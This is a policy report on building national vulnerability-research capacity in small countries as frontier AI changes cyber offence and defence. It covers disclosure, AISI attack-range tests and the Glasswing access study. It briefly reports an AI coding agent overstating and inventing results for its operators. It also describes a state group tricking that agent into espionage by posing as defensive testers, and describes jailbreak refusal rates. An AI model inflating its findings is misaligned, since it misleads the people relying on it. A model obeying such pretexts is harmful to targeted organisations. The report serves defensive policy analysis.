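# How small countries can build the cyber defence research they need to benefit from frontier AI

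## What national cyber defence research is and why AI makes it matter

National cyber defence research is the work a state does or funds to find flaws in the software and equipment its society relies on, confirm that they are real, and get them repaired before an attacker uses them. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method or program for using one. Large states do this research inside their security and intelligence agencies, and big technology companies do it on their own products, while small countries have mostly waited for the results.

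AI has put that arrangement in question. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, can now find mistakes in code quickly and cheaply, an ability that both attackers and defenders can use. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that AI had a part in recent intrusions into US and Canadian systems, and that NATO's defenders use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Whether a small country can use AI to defend itself, or is only attacked with it, may depend on how much of its own research it can do.

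### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In July 2025 Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in SQLite, a small database engine used in phones, web browsers and other software. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), only attackers had known of the flaw until then, and the repair came out before they could use it. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly stopped a real-world attempt to exploit a vulnerability. If the attackers had used the flaw before a repair existed, it would have been a zero-day vulnerability.

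Somebody first has to check a suspected flaw by reproducing it on a test copy of the software and working out what an attacker could gain from it. AI models add to this work because they flag many suspected flaws, some of which aren't real. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic to run an espionage campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the agent overstated and invented results so often that the operators had to verify its work by hand. Defenders have the same problem, and they also have a duty not to overwhelm software maintainers with false alarms.

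The finder then reports the flaw, usually through coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling whoever can repair it and publishing the details only after a repair or a deadline. Sometimes the finder cannot reach the supplier, or the two cannot agree on a date, so a coordinator mediates. CIRCL (2026), a response team in Luxembourg, acts as a coordinator by receiving reports, helping the people who send them, contacting the affected organisations and negotiating the timetable.

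Most flaws that become public also get a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a voluntary international effort, so that people in different countries can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *Researcher Reservation Guidelines*, finders should contact the supplier before asking for a number. The bodies that issue numbers include suppliers, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams, and CIRCL joined them in May 2026. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the body whose remit fits best, often the supplier, the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that body refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher-level body takes over the decision.

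The finder of a flaw can request a CVE number from MITRE, the US-funded nonprofit that runs the CVE programme, if the supplier does not issue numbers, will not request one and does not answer. MITRE and the US cybersecurity agency CISA are the only two organisations at the programme's top level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*, although the EU's agency, ENISA, hopes to join them by early 2027. Small countries therefore depend on institutions they do not control even for the naming of flaws.

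Under the rules, the issuing bodies should assign a flaw a number whether or not a fix exists, and NIST, the US standards agency, points out that neither they nor MITRE help anyone to patch. The rules also advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available. This matters to a small country because it would normally exclude a tax system or land register built to order for one government. A flaw in such a system will not appear in the public list, so a security tool that matches installed software against the list will not find it.

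The supplier writes the repair, or patch. If the flaw is in a shared component such as SQLite, every manufacturer that built the flawed version into a product then has to ship its own update. The operator of each system, such as a ministry or a water company, has to install it. The exposure window is the number of days between the first working exploit for a flaw and the day the last operator installs the repair. Publishing a patch can lead to that first exploit, because attackers compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

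Defenders now have much less time to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a defence doctrine for small states, and its co-authors include the head of Estonia's National Cyber Security Centre. It cites industry figures showing that, for widely exploited flaws, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days by 2023. Attackers now sometimes have an exploit before the flaw is disclosed.

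### Research and response

A national response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, handles a country's cyber incidents and warnings. It passes on news of published flaws and helps organisations that report a break-in to limit the damage and recover. A research group starts earlier, by looking for software flaws that nobody has yet reported, confirming them and working out how to fix them.

Incident response and research overlap somewhat. CIRCL handles incidents and also coordinates the disclosure of flaws, and a good investigator may well find a new flaw while tracing an intrusion. But a response team has to schedule its work around incidents, and a team of ten that stops its other work for each ransomware case will not spend three months reading the code of a hospital records system. Many small countries have a response team but no research group.

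Such a country learns of the SQLite flaw when a number and a patch are published. Its response team sends out a warning, and operators install the update. The country is safer without having found or checked the flaw itself. This is spillover, the protection a country gets when someone elsewhere finds and repairs a flaw in software it also uses. Spillover requires little of the receiving country beyond installing updates, and any case for national research has to account for it. But it does not extend to a tax system that only one government runs. If nobody in the country examines that system, the response team may first learn of a flaw in it from an intrusion.

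In this report, research capacity means the people, legal authority, test systems and computing needed to find flaws, check them and get them repaired. The people must be able to tell a real flaw from one that is plausible but made up. They need legal authority because probing someone else's system without permission is a crime in many countries, and test systems because it is unsafe to try an exploit on a working power grid. Computing includes some way of running a capable AI model. This might be a restricted model, which is a model or a version with fewer refusals that its developer gives only to vetted users, or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers.

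The list does not include training a frontier model, which Woodward and Rogoyski judge to be out of reach for states that start with little. They conclude that dependent states most need the capacity to "evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can obtain".

### Small countries, middle powers and the word "sovereign"

In this report, a small country is a state with no frontier AI developer and too few security specialists to cover every defensive task itself. Population matters only indirectly. Estonia fits this definition and has lived with the problem longer than most, having come under a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. Raieste and colleagues think most nations now share Estonia's position, in that they face more attacks than they have the capacity to defend against and "are, in effect, the smaller force".

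The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada also depend on foreign frontier models, but they have large security agencies and many specialists, so they are better described as middle powers than as small countries. The distinction matters because middle powers produce much of the written debate, and their concerns shape it. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, treats access to frontier models, chips and energy as a tool of statecraft. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers whether a coalition of middle powers could build a "third stack", a set of AI technology independent of both the United States and China. Neither concern has much to do with a small country's need for people who can read the code of systems such as its land register.

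A country whose whole cyber staff is one small response team would have nobody to point a frontier model at the right system or judge its output, even with guaranteed access. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise say that no investment in states with little capability works without people who can evaluate, adapt and operate the systems. Yet they also apply their conclusion about Britain to dependent states in general. They find Britain's remaining exposure "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical", since it cannot buy a guarantee of continued access to American models. Extending that finding looks doubtful, because Britain's public AI computing grew roughly tenfold within a year, and it has both an AI Security Institute and a National Cyber Security Centre able to test what models can do.

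The word "sovereign" causes confusion because writers use it for anything from full self-sufficiency to a mild preference for domestic suppliers. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions, "rather than literal autarky". A Carnegie Endowment framework (2026) applies the idea to eight layers of technology and policy, including cybersecurity. Helberg (2026), writing as a US Under Secretary of State, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that a country that rebuilds the whole AI stack at home will stay a generation behind.

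This report uses "sovereign" in a narrower sense, to mean a capability that the country directs itself and that still works if a foreign supplier stops supplying it. The capability does not have to be made at home. A team that runs foreign software on imported chips qualifies if it chooses its own targets and has a tested fallback. Helberg's objection has little force against this kind of sovereignty, because such a team duplicates nothing.

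The condition about suppliers stopping is based on a real case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model did not return until 1 July.

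### The claim that a country without research capacity gets mainly the harm

The central claim runs as follows.

1. AI makes attacks cheaper for those who target small countries.
2. The defensive gain from AI goes to those who can choose what to examine, check the findings and get repairs made.
3. A country cannot wholly buy or borrow that ability.

Therefore a country that lacks the ability gets the harm of these models and little of the benefit.

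Several recent works lean towards this conclusion but do not state it in these terms. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) connects access to frontier AI with institutional capacity. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, also stressed institutional capacity in September 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski prioritise the capacity to evaluate and operate models over the capacity to build them.

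Others would spend the effort elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises leaders to secure access to frontier capabilities first, rather than try to own every model and data centre. Some, including Woodward and Rogoyski in part, hold that patching, careful handling of passwords and monitoring still provide most of the protection. Others would leave the job to the large vendors, whose fixes reach everyone. The closest statement of that view is an open letter that Otto (2026) reported in August in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others call for rapid AI-powered defence during a narrow "defenders' window", but this does not imply that small states need not take part.

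The premise that attacks now take less effort is the best supported. Raieste and colleagues estimate that each additional attempt took an attacker months of expert work in 2018 and takes hours of computing in 2026. They add that attackers used to pick a few targets carefully and can now try many at once. This probably hurts small countries more than large ones, because attackers with limited expert time had some reason to spend it on richer victims. The stakes were clear even before AI was a factor. In 2022, a ransomware campaign against Costa Rica's government led the country to declare a national emergency.

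The premise about who gains is only partly right. Woodward and Rogoyski write that defensive leverage goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems. They apply research on trailing-edge organisations to whole states. These organisations have few resources and old systems, and they face AI-aided attackers but are slow to adopt AI defences. The analogy is reasonable, but Woodward and Rogoyski don't measure how states have fared. Their claim is also about having the model, while the premise is about the work around it. A government could meet all three of their conditions and still end up with a thousand unchecked reports about systems that hardly matter.

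The SQLite case counts against the premise, because everyone who installed the update benefited, whatever their own capacity to choose or check. The premise therefore holds much better for software that few others use than for software that everybody uses, and how far it supports the argument depends on how much a country's critical systems rely on each kind.

The remaining premise depends on the word "wholly". A government can hire a foreign testing firm, share a laboratory with its neighbours or pay for a managed service. But it cannot as easily hand over the decision about which systems must not fail, the legal permission to test them, or the authority to make a reluctant operator install a fix. It also needs someone who can tell whether a contractor did good work. It is unclear how many people a government needs for the work it must keep, but it could be only a handful.

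The claim can also be read in two ways, which need different evidence. The strong reading is that no country gets much defensive benefit from AI without research capacity. A single country that did well on vendors' updates and diligent patching alone would refute this, and spillover makes such a country easy to imagine. The weak reading is that research capacity increases the benefit. This is harder to refute but less useful by itself, because a finance minister will want to know how large the increase is and whether spending the same money on something else would buy more protection.

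Estonia's doctrine fits the weak reading better, because none of its six steps is a programme to find new flaws. Raieste and colleagues list the steps in the order a state should take them: choose the functions that must not fail, harden the services that digital trust depends on, enforce minimum standards, give defenders legal authority to act within hours, mobilise the population, and be open with the public about attacks.

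## Estimating how exposed a country is as AI attack tools spread

The argument's first premise is that AI makes attacks cheaper for those who target small countries. Tests of what models can do provide direct evidence about this premise. But a country's exposure also depends on who can get models that help with attacks, how long the country takes to fix flaws in its systems, and how much it loses when an attack succeeds.

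### What models can do in tests

The most detailed public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has AI models attack simulated company networks, or cyber ranges. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, on a range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

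That network was an easy target because the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and tracks the length of security task, measured in expert working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the slower rate the length grows almost threefold in a year, and at the faster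 rate almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models complete nearly all of them.

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The range has no deliberate way in and imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and protective software on the machines. To succeed, a model had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section, without hints about how to do it.

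*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model completed the test in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The newer model therefore cut both time and cost by about 60%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April.

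*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make a public model refuse such work. The protective software ran automatically, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One of the stronger Windows defences was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines that AISI expected them to break into first.

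How far to discount the result depends on the defender. A large bank has analysts on duty all night, so an intruder would have to go unnoticed for hours, which Zero Energy did not test. A water company in a small country may have nobody watching after five o'clock, so Zero Energy's lack of a security team is fairly realistic for that company. Zero Energy was also tidier than most real networks, with no forgotten old machines and no staff to trick. It had no cloud login services, which most organisations now rely on, so the result is a weaker guide to how those organisations would fare.

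Recent tests suggest that AI models still could not break the hardest targets this autumn. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials on real software and hardware, run before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". But few systems in a small country's ministries are likely to be that difficult to attack, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

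### How the ability reaches attackers

Ordinary customers cannot switch off the safeguards. An attacker who wants a model that will comply has to trick a commercial one, buy access to a compliant model from a criminal, or download a model that nobody supervises.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators deceived Anthropic's coding agent by telling it that it was doing defensive security testing, then had it do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The agent scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. It targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them, mostly with simple open-source tools.

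Raieste and colleagues note that independent commentators dispute how autonomous the model was. For a country estimating its exposure, that dispute matters less than the fact that the operators could work on thirty targets while stepping in at only a few points.

Developers have since made deception harder. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on prompts designed to trick it into prohibited cyber work, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and an attacker can keep rephrasing. But an attacker who keeps trying risks further restrictions, because OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky and limits what they can do.

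An account does leave traces with the company that runs the model, and Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign. A small country cannot see those traces, so it has to rely on a foreign company to look for them and pass on a warning. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic reported in September 2026 and linked to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. Between March and August the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence bodies. Saxton finds another case in Anthropic's report, involving two undergraduate students, at least as worrying because it took so little to run.

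Criminal services let attackers use AI models without an account in their own name. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in late November that attackers were combining ready-made attack programs with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Security testers originally used such programs to probe their clients' networks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names Artex as the most prominent. Artex was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

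These programs search a network exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, but only if a country has people monitoring its networks. The NCSC expects that later programs may be quieter.

Suppliers cannot cut off attackers' access to open-weight models once they are released, because nobody can recall the files or monitor how people use them. These models also catch up with the leading models quickly. In July one of them, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the delay is often less than a year. If that holds, attackers could run a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra on their own computers before the end of 2027, without refusals and without an account that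 a supplier could suspend.

Whether the delay matters in the long run depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues compare models trained on a fixed budget with models whose budgets keep growing exponentially. They prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero. On many measures without a limit, the better-funded models keep their lead. The same distinction applies to hacking, though the paper is not about it. When a town hall has not updated its server for a year, attackers' success at breaking in has an upper limit, because once a cheap model succeeds every time, a better one adds nothing. Success against defenders who also keep improving has no obvious limit. So if a country does not improve its defences, attackers will need only cheap, widely available models, even if the best ones stay scarce.

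### Trailing-edge organisations and the offence-defence balance

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that whether AI favours attack or defence differs sharply between organisations that invest in security and those that do not. They start from earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) on what happens when both sides spend more. The increase helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

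As attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding flaws, the number of flaws an attacker can use rises at first and then falls. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of one another. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone finds. On average, that leaves 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws, which is 9 when *p* is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Real systems are messier because, as Murphy and Stone point out, new features and even repairs introduce new flaws.

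The calculation assumes that the defender keeps up, but the trailing-edge organisations Murphy and Stone write about do not. If such an organisation's chance of finding a flaw stays at 10% while the attacker's rises to 90%, the attacker has 81 usable flaws instead of 9. A more capable model helps the organisation only when somebody there uses it or applies the repairs that come from it.

Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures that show how common this is. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Until recently, going without these measures may have been a reasonable risk, because attacks needed skilled people at many stages. Vulnerable organisations outnumbered skilled attackers, who chose the most profitable targets. As evidence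 of the shortage of attackers, Murphy and Stone point to research on the ransomware group Conti, which advertised jobs that required considerable training.

When AI makes the labour of an attack cheaper, more organisations become worth attacking. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of extorting $50,000 from an organisation. The expected return is $1,000, so the attack would lose money if it took $5,000 of an expert's time, but make money if it took $200 of computing. The organisation becomes a profitable target even though its defences and wealth have not changed. These figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of arrest, which Murphy and Stone believe keeps attacks below the level that economics alone would predict.

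In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argued that the balance between offence and defence exists only between a particular attacker and a particular defender, and that each side's costs depend mostly on how well it manages complex technology. She argued that attackers had succeeded largely because many defenders ran their systems badly and attackers often had simpler goals. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, very likely cost its makers much more than it cost the defenders.

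Her argument is fairly encouraging for small states, since an organisation can be well run without being big. But AI seems to be reducing the skill that attackers need faster than the skill that defenders need. An attack program now supplies much of the organisation that a criminal group once had to build. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) covers a post in which an NCSC official argued that defenders can't hand over their work as freely. Part of the reason, according to Raieste and colleagues, is that an attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails, while a defensive system that reacts to a false alarm may cut off a hospital or freeze payments. Many defensive actions are also acts of public authority, so they have to be lawful and reversible.

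Murphy and Stone apply the term "trailing-edge" to organisations, but it might also describe a whole state. In one respect it fits small states even better than companies. Small states are less profitable targets, and language also gave many of them some protection, because a foreign gang had trouble writing a convincing email in Estonian or Icelandic. Raieste and colleagues list localisation among the tasks AI now performs, including writing phishing messages tuned to local dialects.

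A state differs from a firm in other respects. Attackers often want something from it besides money. Raieste and colleagues think the usual aim of a sustained campaign is to make a government look broken to its own citizens, and a small country was never too poor to be worth attacking for that purpose. A state can also set minimum standards for everyone on its territory, which no company can do. Finally, a state contains many organisations, and some are much better defended than others. A country may have an excellent tax authority and forty neglected municipalities, so a single national score for exposure would hide what a government most needs to know, which is where it is most exposed.

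### The exposure window

A government can measure how long a known flaw stays usable to attackers. If the first working exploit appears *E* days after the flaw is disclosed and operators finish installing the repair *R* days after disclosure, the exposure window is *R* − *E* days, or zero if the repair comes first.

| Repair complete (day) | First exploit (day) | Exposure window (days) |
|---|---|---|
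| 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 30 | 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

An operator that took 30 days to repair a vulnerability after disclosure was safe when exploits took 60 days to arrive. Once exploits began to arrive on day 5, the same operator was exposed for 25 days. A further drop to day 1 adds only four days of exposure, and a drop from there to the day of disclosure would add only one more. For slow operators, most of the increase in exposure from faster exploits has therefore already happened, and they are now exposed for nearly as long as they take to make the repair. Cutting the repair time from 30 days to 10 would remove 20 days of exposure.

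The middle of the table resembles recent history. Raieste and colleagues cite a fall in the time from disclosure to exploit, from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. For an operator that takes 30 days to repair a flaw, the window of exposure grows from nothing to 25 days. For 2026 they put the time to exploit at days or sometimes hours. If attackers already have an exploit ten days before disclosure, *E* is −10 and the window for a 30-day repair is 40 days. Quick patching cannot shorten the first ten days, when only detecting the intruder or keeping the system off the internet helps.

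The series is an imperfect guide to national exposure because it covers only widely exploited flaws, and attackers never use most flaws. It is also an average, so some exploits surely arrived within days even in 2018, and an operator that took 30 days to patch was not quite as safe as the top row suggests. Most of the fall came before 2024, when models could do little of this work, so AI cannot account for much of it. But AI could lead to equally quick exploits for many more flaws.

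Repair times vary far more between types of system than exploit times do. Browsers, phones and modern cloud services can receive a tested fix very quickly. Raieste and colleagues expect AI to do the most damage where systems are easy to attack and slow to patch, such as industrial controllers, medical devices and the old systems behind much of government and banking. A country should therefore record repair times separately for each type of system, because quickly patched laptops would make an average over all its computers look good.

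Other defensive measures are also slow. Saxton describes an attacker who needs three hours to get from a stolen login token to full administrator rights, and government teams that need weeks to deploy a new detection rule, partly because a change board has to approve it. A government could shorten that delay by letting the security team act first and explain afterwards, but more researchers would not shorten it.

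### Whether attacks have risen

A surge in discovered flaws does not necessarily bring an equal surge in attacks. Murphy and Stone note that there were already more flaws than attackers could exploit. If, for illustration, researchers recorded 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1.4% of them each year, the typical flaw would be no more dangerous in the second year.

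If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total number of flaws grows, the number exploited still rises, in this example from 700 to 1,400. A real count made soon after the flaws come out would also be too low, because attackers would have had little time to use the newest ones and researchers would have had little time to notice. Break-ins are most likely to go unnoticed at poorly monitored organisations, and small countries probably have more than their share of such organisations.

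Multiplying the number of exploited flaws by the window gives a rough estimate of exposure. Suppose a country's essential services run software affected by 2% of those flaws, or 14 in the first year and 28 in the second. If exploits appear on day 5 and repairs on day 30, each flaw is open for 25 days, and the yearly total rises from 350 flaw-days to 700. If operators cut their repair time to 10 days, the second year's total falls to 140. All these figures are assumptions, and a national team would replace the 2% with a count from its own inventory. The method treats all flaws alike, although one in an internet-facing firewall may matter more than twenty in office software.

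The example makes fast repair look easier than it is. An operator doesn't know in advance which flaws attackers will pick, so it has to install nearly every patch quickly or rank the flaws well. There are also many more patches to install. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. An understaffed hospital that took 30 days to install patches in 2025 could easily slip to 45, so the discoveries that protect better-run organisations would leave it exposed for longer.

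Sceptics can point out that the predicted wave of attacks has been slow to come. One of their arguments, as summarised by Epoch AI, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its release brought no catastrophe. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. But in September, and again in early November, Martin reported record numbers of patches and no matching rise in attacks or exploitation.

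The first sign of a change came on 24 November, when the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with reports from several sectors. This could still be consistent with the earlier reports, because criminals who used to work by hand may have switched to AI tools, which would increase AI-assisted attacks but not the total. The NCSC gave no figures that would show whether this had happened. It said that the weaknesses involved were all familiar and that good basic practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Woodward and Rogoyski say much the same of earlier campaigns, which relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet.

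The test results and the tools criminals now have strongly support the premise that attacks have become cheaper. The evidence that small countries have already suffered more attacks as a result is much weaker. Britain produces most of the public reporting, and few small states publish anything comparable. A small country could cheaply improve the evidence by having its response team record, for every incident, how the intruder got in and how long a patch had been available.

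### Costa Rica in 2022

In April 2022 Conti, the group whose job advertisements Murphy and Stone mention, broke into the Costa Rican finance ministry's network. It stole data, encrypted systems and demanded $10 million, which the government refused to pay. The ministry shut down its tax and customs platforms, and customs officers and importers went back to paper. Attackers hit other public bodies in the following weeks. On 8 May Rodrigo Chaves, who had just become president, declared a national emergency. At the end of the month another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals, and doctors lost access to digital patient records.

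Businesses lost about $30 million a day while the platforms were down, according to estimates made at the time. That was roughly a sixth of Costa Rica's daily output, although some of the lost trade was only delayed. The same sum would be a tiny share of a large economy's output. In this country of five million people, one ministry's network handled customs for everybody, and few specialists were available to rebuild it during a second attack.

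All this happened before capable AI agents existed, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is now. It does show what the cheaper attempts described above could lead to if they succeeded. Conti needed trained people for each intrusion, which limited how many governments it could attack at once.

According to the security firm AdvIntel, the intruders got in by an ordinary method, using stolen login details for a remote-access connection. A second login check would probably have kept them out, but searching the customs software for unknown flaws would not have.

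## Deciding which software a country must examine itself

A small country's few researchers can read only a fraction of the code its society runs on, and large companies with better tools already search some of it. What the country should examine itself therefore depends on how much protection it would get without doing any research of its own. There was little evidence on this until 2026, when Anthropic gave its strongest model to a chosen group of companies, which created a rough experiment.

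### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of American organisations for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. IBM joined in May. Independent researchers could not use the model, and Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models.

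Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that fixing flaws in its partners' software, which much of the world runs on, "reduces risk for billions of end users". On this view, a small country can leave finding flaws to the vendors and install their updates.

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026), of Queen Mary University of London, measured the effect of access to the model. Mosk counted the flaws published each month in the products of the 13 firms with early access, from six months before the launch to six months after. The study compared these firms mainly with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, and also with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and several banks. The second comparison stops in May because on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations without naming them. The data cover all 176,384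 flaws that received a CVE number and appeared between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 listed only in China's national database. Mosk matched them with two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. For the number of flaws *N* that a firm publishes in a month, Mosk estimates

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

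The firm effect accounts for Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a router maker, and the month effect accounts for anything that raises every firm's numbers at once. β measures the extra growth at firms with the model. Mosk estimates it at 0.784, which means disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, since e^0.784 is about 2.2. A firm that had published 29 flaws a month would publish about 36 more. When Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared.

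The number of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Flaws that an attacker can use remotely without a password roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a record. The number of published flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

Repair did not slow down, at least for the flaws Mosk could follow. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when a fix came out. Estimates based on those records rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the firms with access. But the data leave out flaws that nobody has yet repaired or published. Anthropic's partners, a larger group than Mosk's 13 firms, reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra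 disclosures a month. Many flaws may therefore be awaiting repair without appearing in the data.

The number of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication, stayed at roughly four a month. Their share of published flaws fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones, but the share can fall simply because firms disclose more flaws. If the 13 firms publish 380 flaws a month, four zero-days make up 1.1% of them. If disclosures rise by 120% and there are still four, the share drops to 0.5%. Mosk also notes this dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Any real drop should come later, because attackers had already developed, before the launch, most of the zero-days they used last summer.

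More reassuringly, publishing so many extra flaws did not noticeably help attackers. The number they exploited within three months stayed about the same. The counts are small, so they rule out a doubling but not a smaller increase.

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, who earn bounties and credit by reporting flaws in other companies' products. Those who had worked only on the covered firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They seem to have moved to software the model had not reached. Part of the fall may reflect a trend that began before the launch, and even the most exposed researchers reported only about one fewer flaw every two years.

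The headline figure makes the model's contribution to all this look more certain than it is. Anthropic chose the firms, and they include some of the richest and most capable software makers in the world. Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules. They must report a flaw to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened these rules around the launch and found none. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws afterwards.

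Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40%. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since that comparison covers only the first two months, when the rise relative to Chinese firms was also smaller. Public models may also explain some of the effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers in February, and when Mosk allowed for a separate jump that month, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. The estimate for the February jump also includes the effect of the partners' early use of Mythos Preview in March, so it does not measure the public model alone.

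### What reaches a small country

Mosk studied firms, so any conclusion about small countries is an inference. The safest is that a country benefits from fixes to widely used products if its operators install them. Mosk could see when a vendor released a fix, but not whether anyone installed it.

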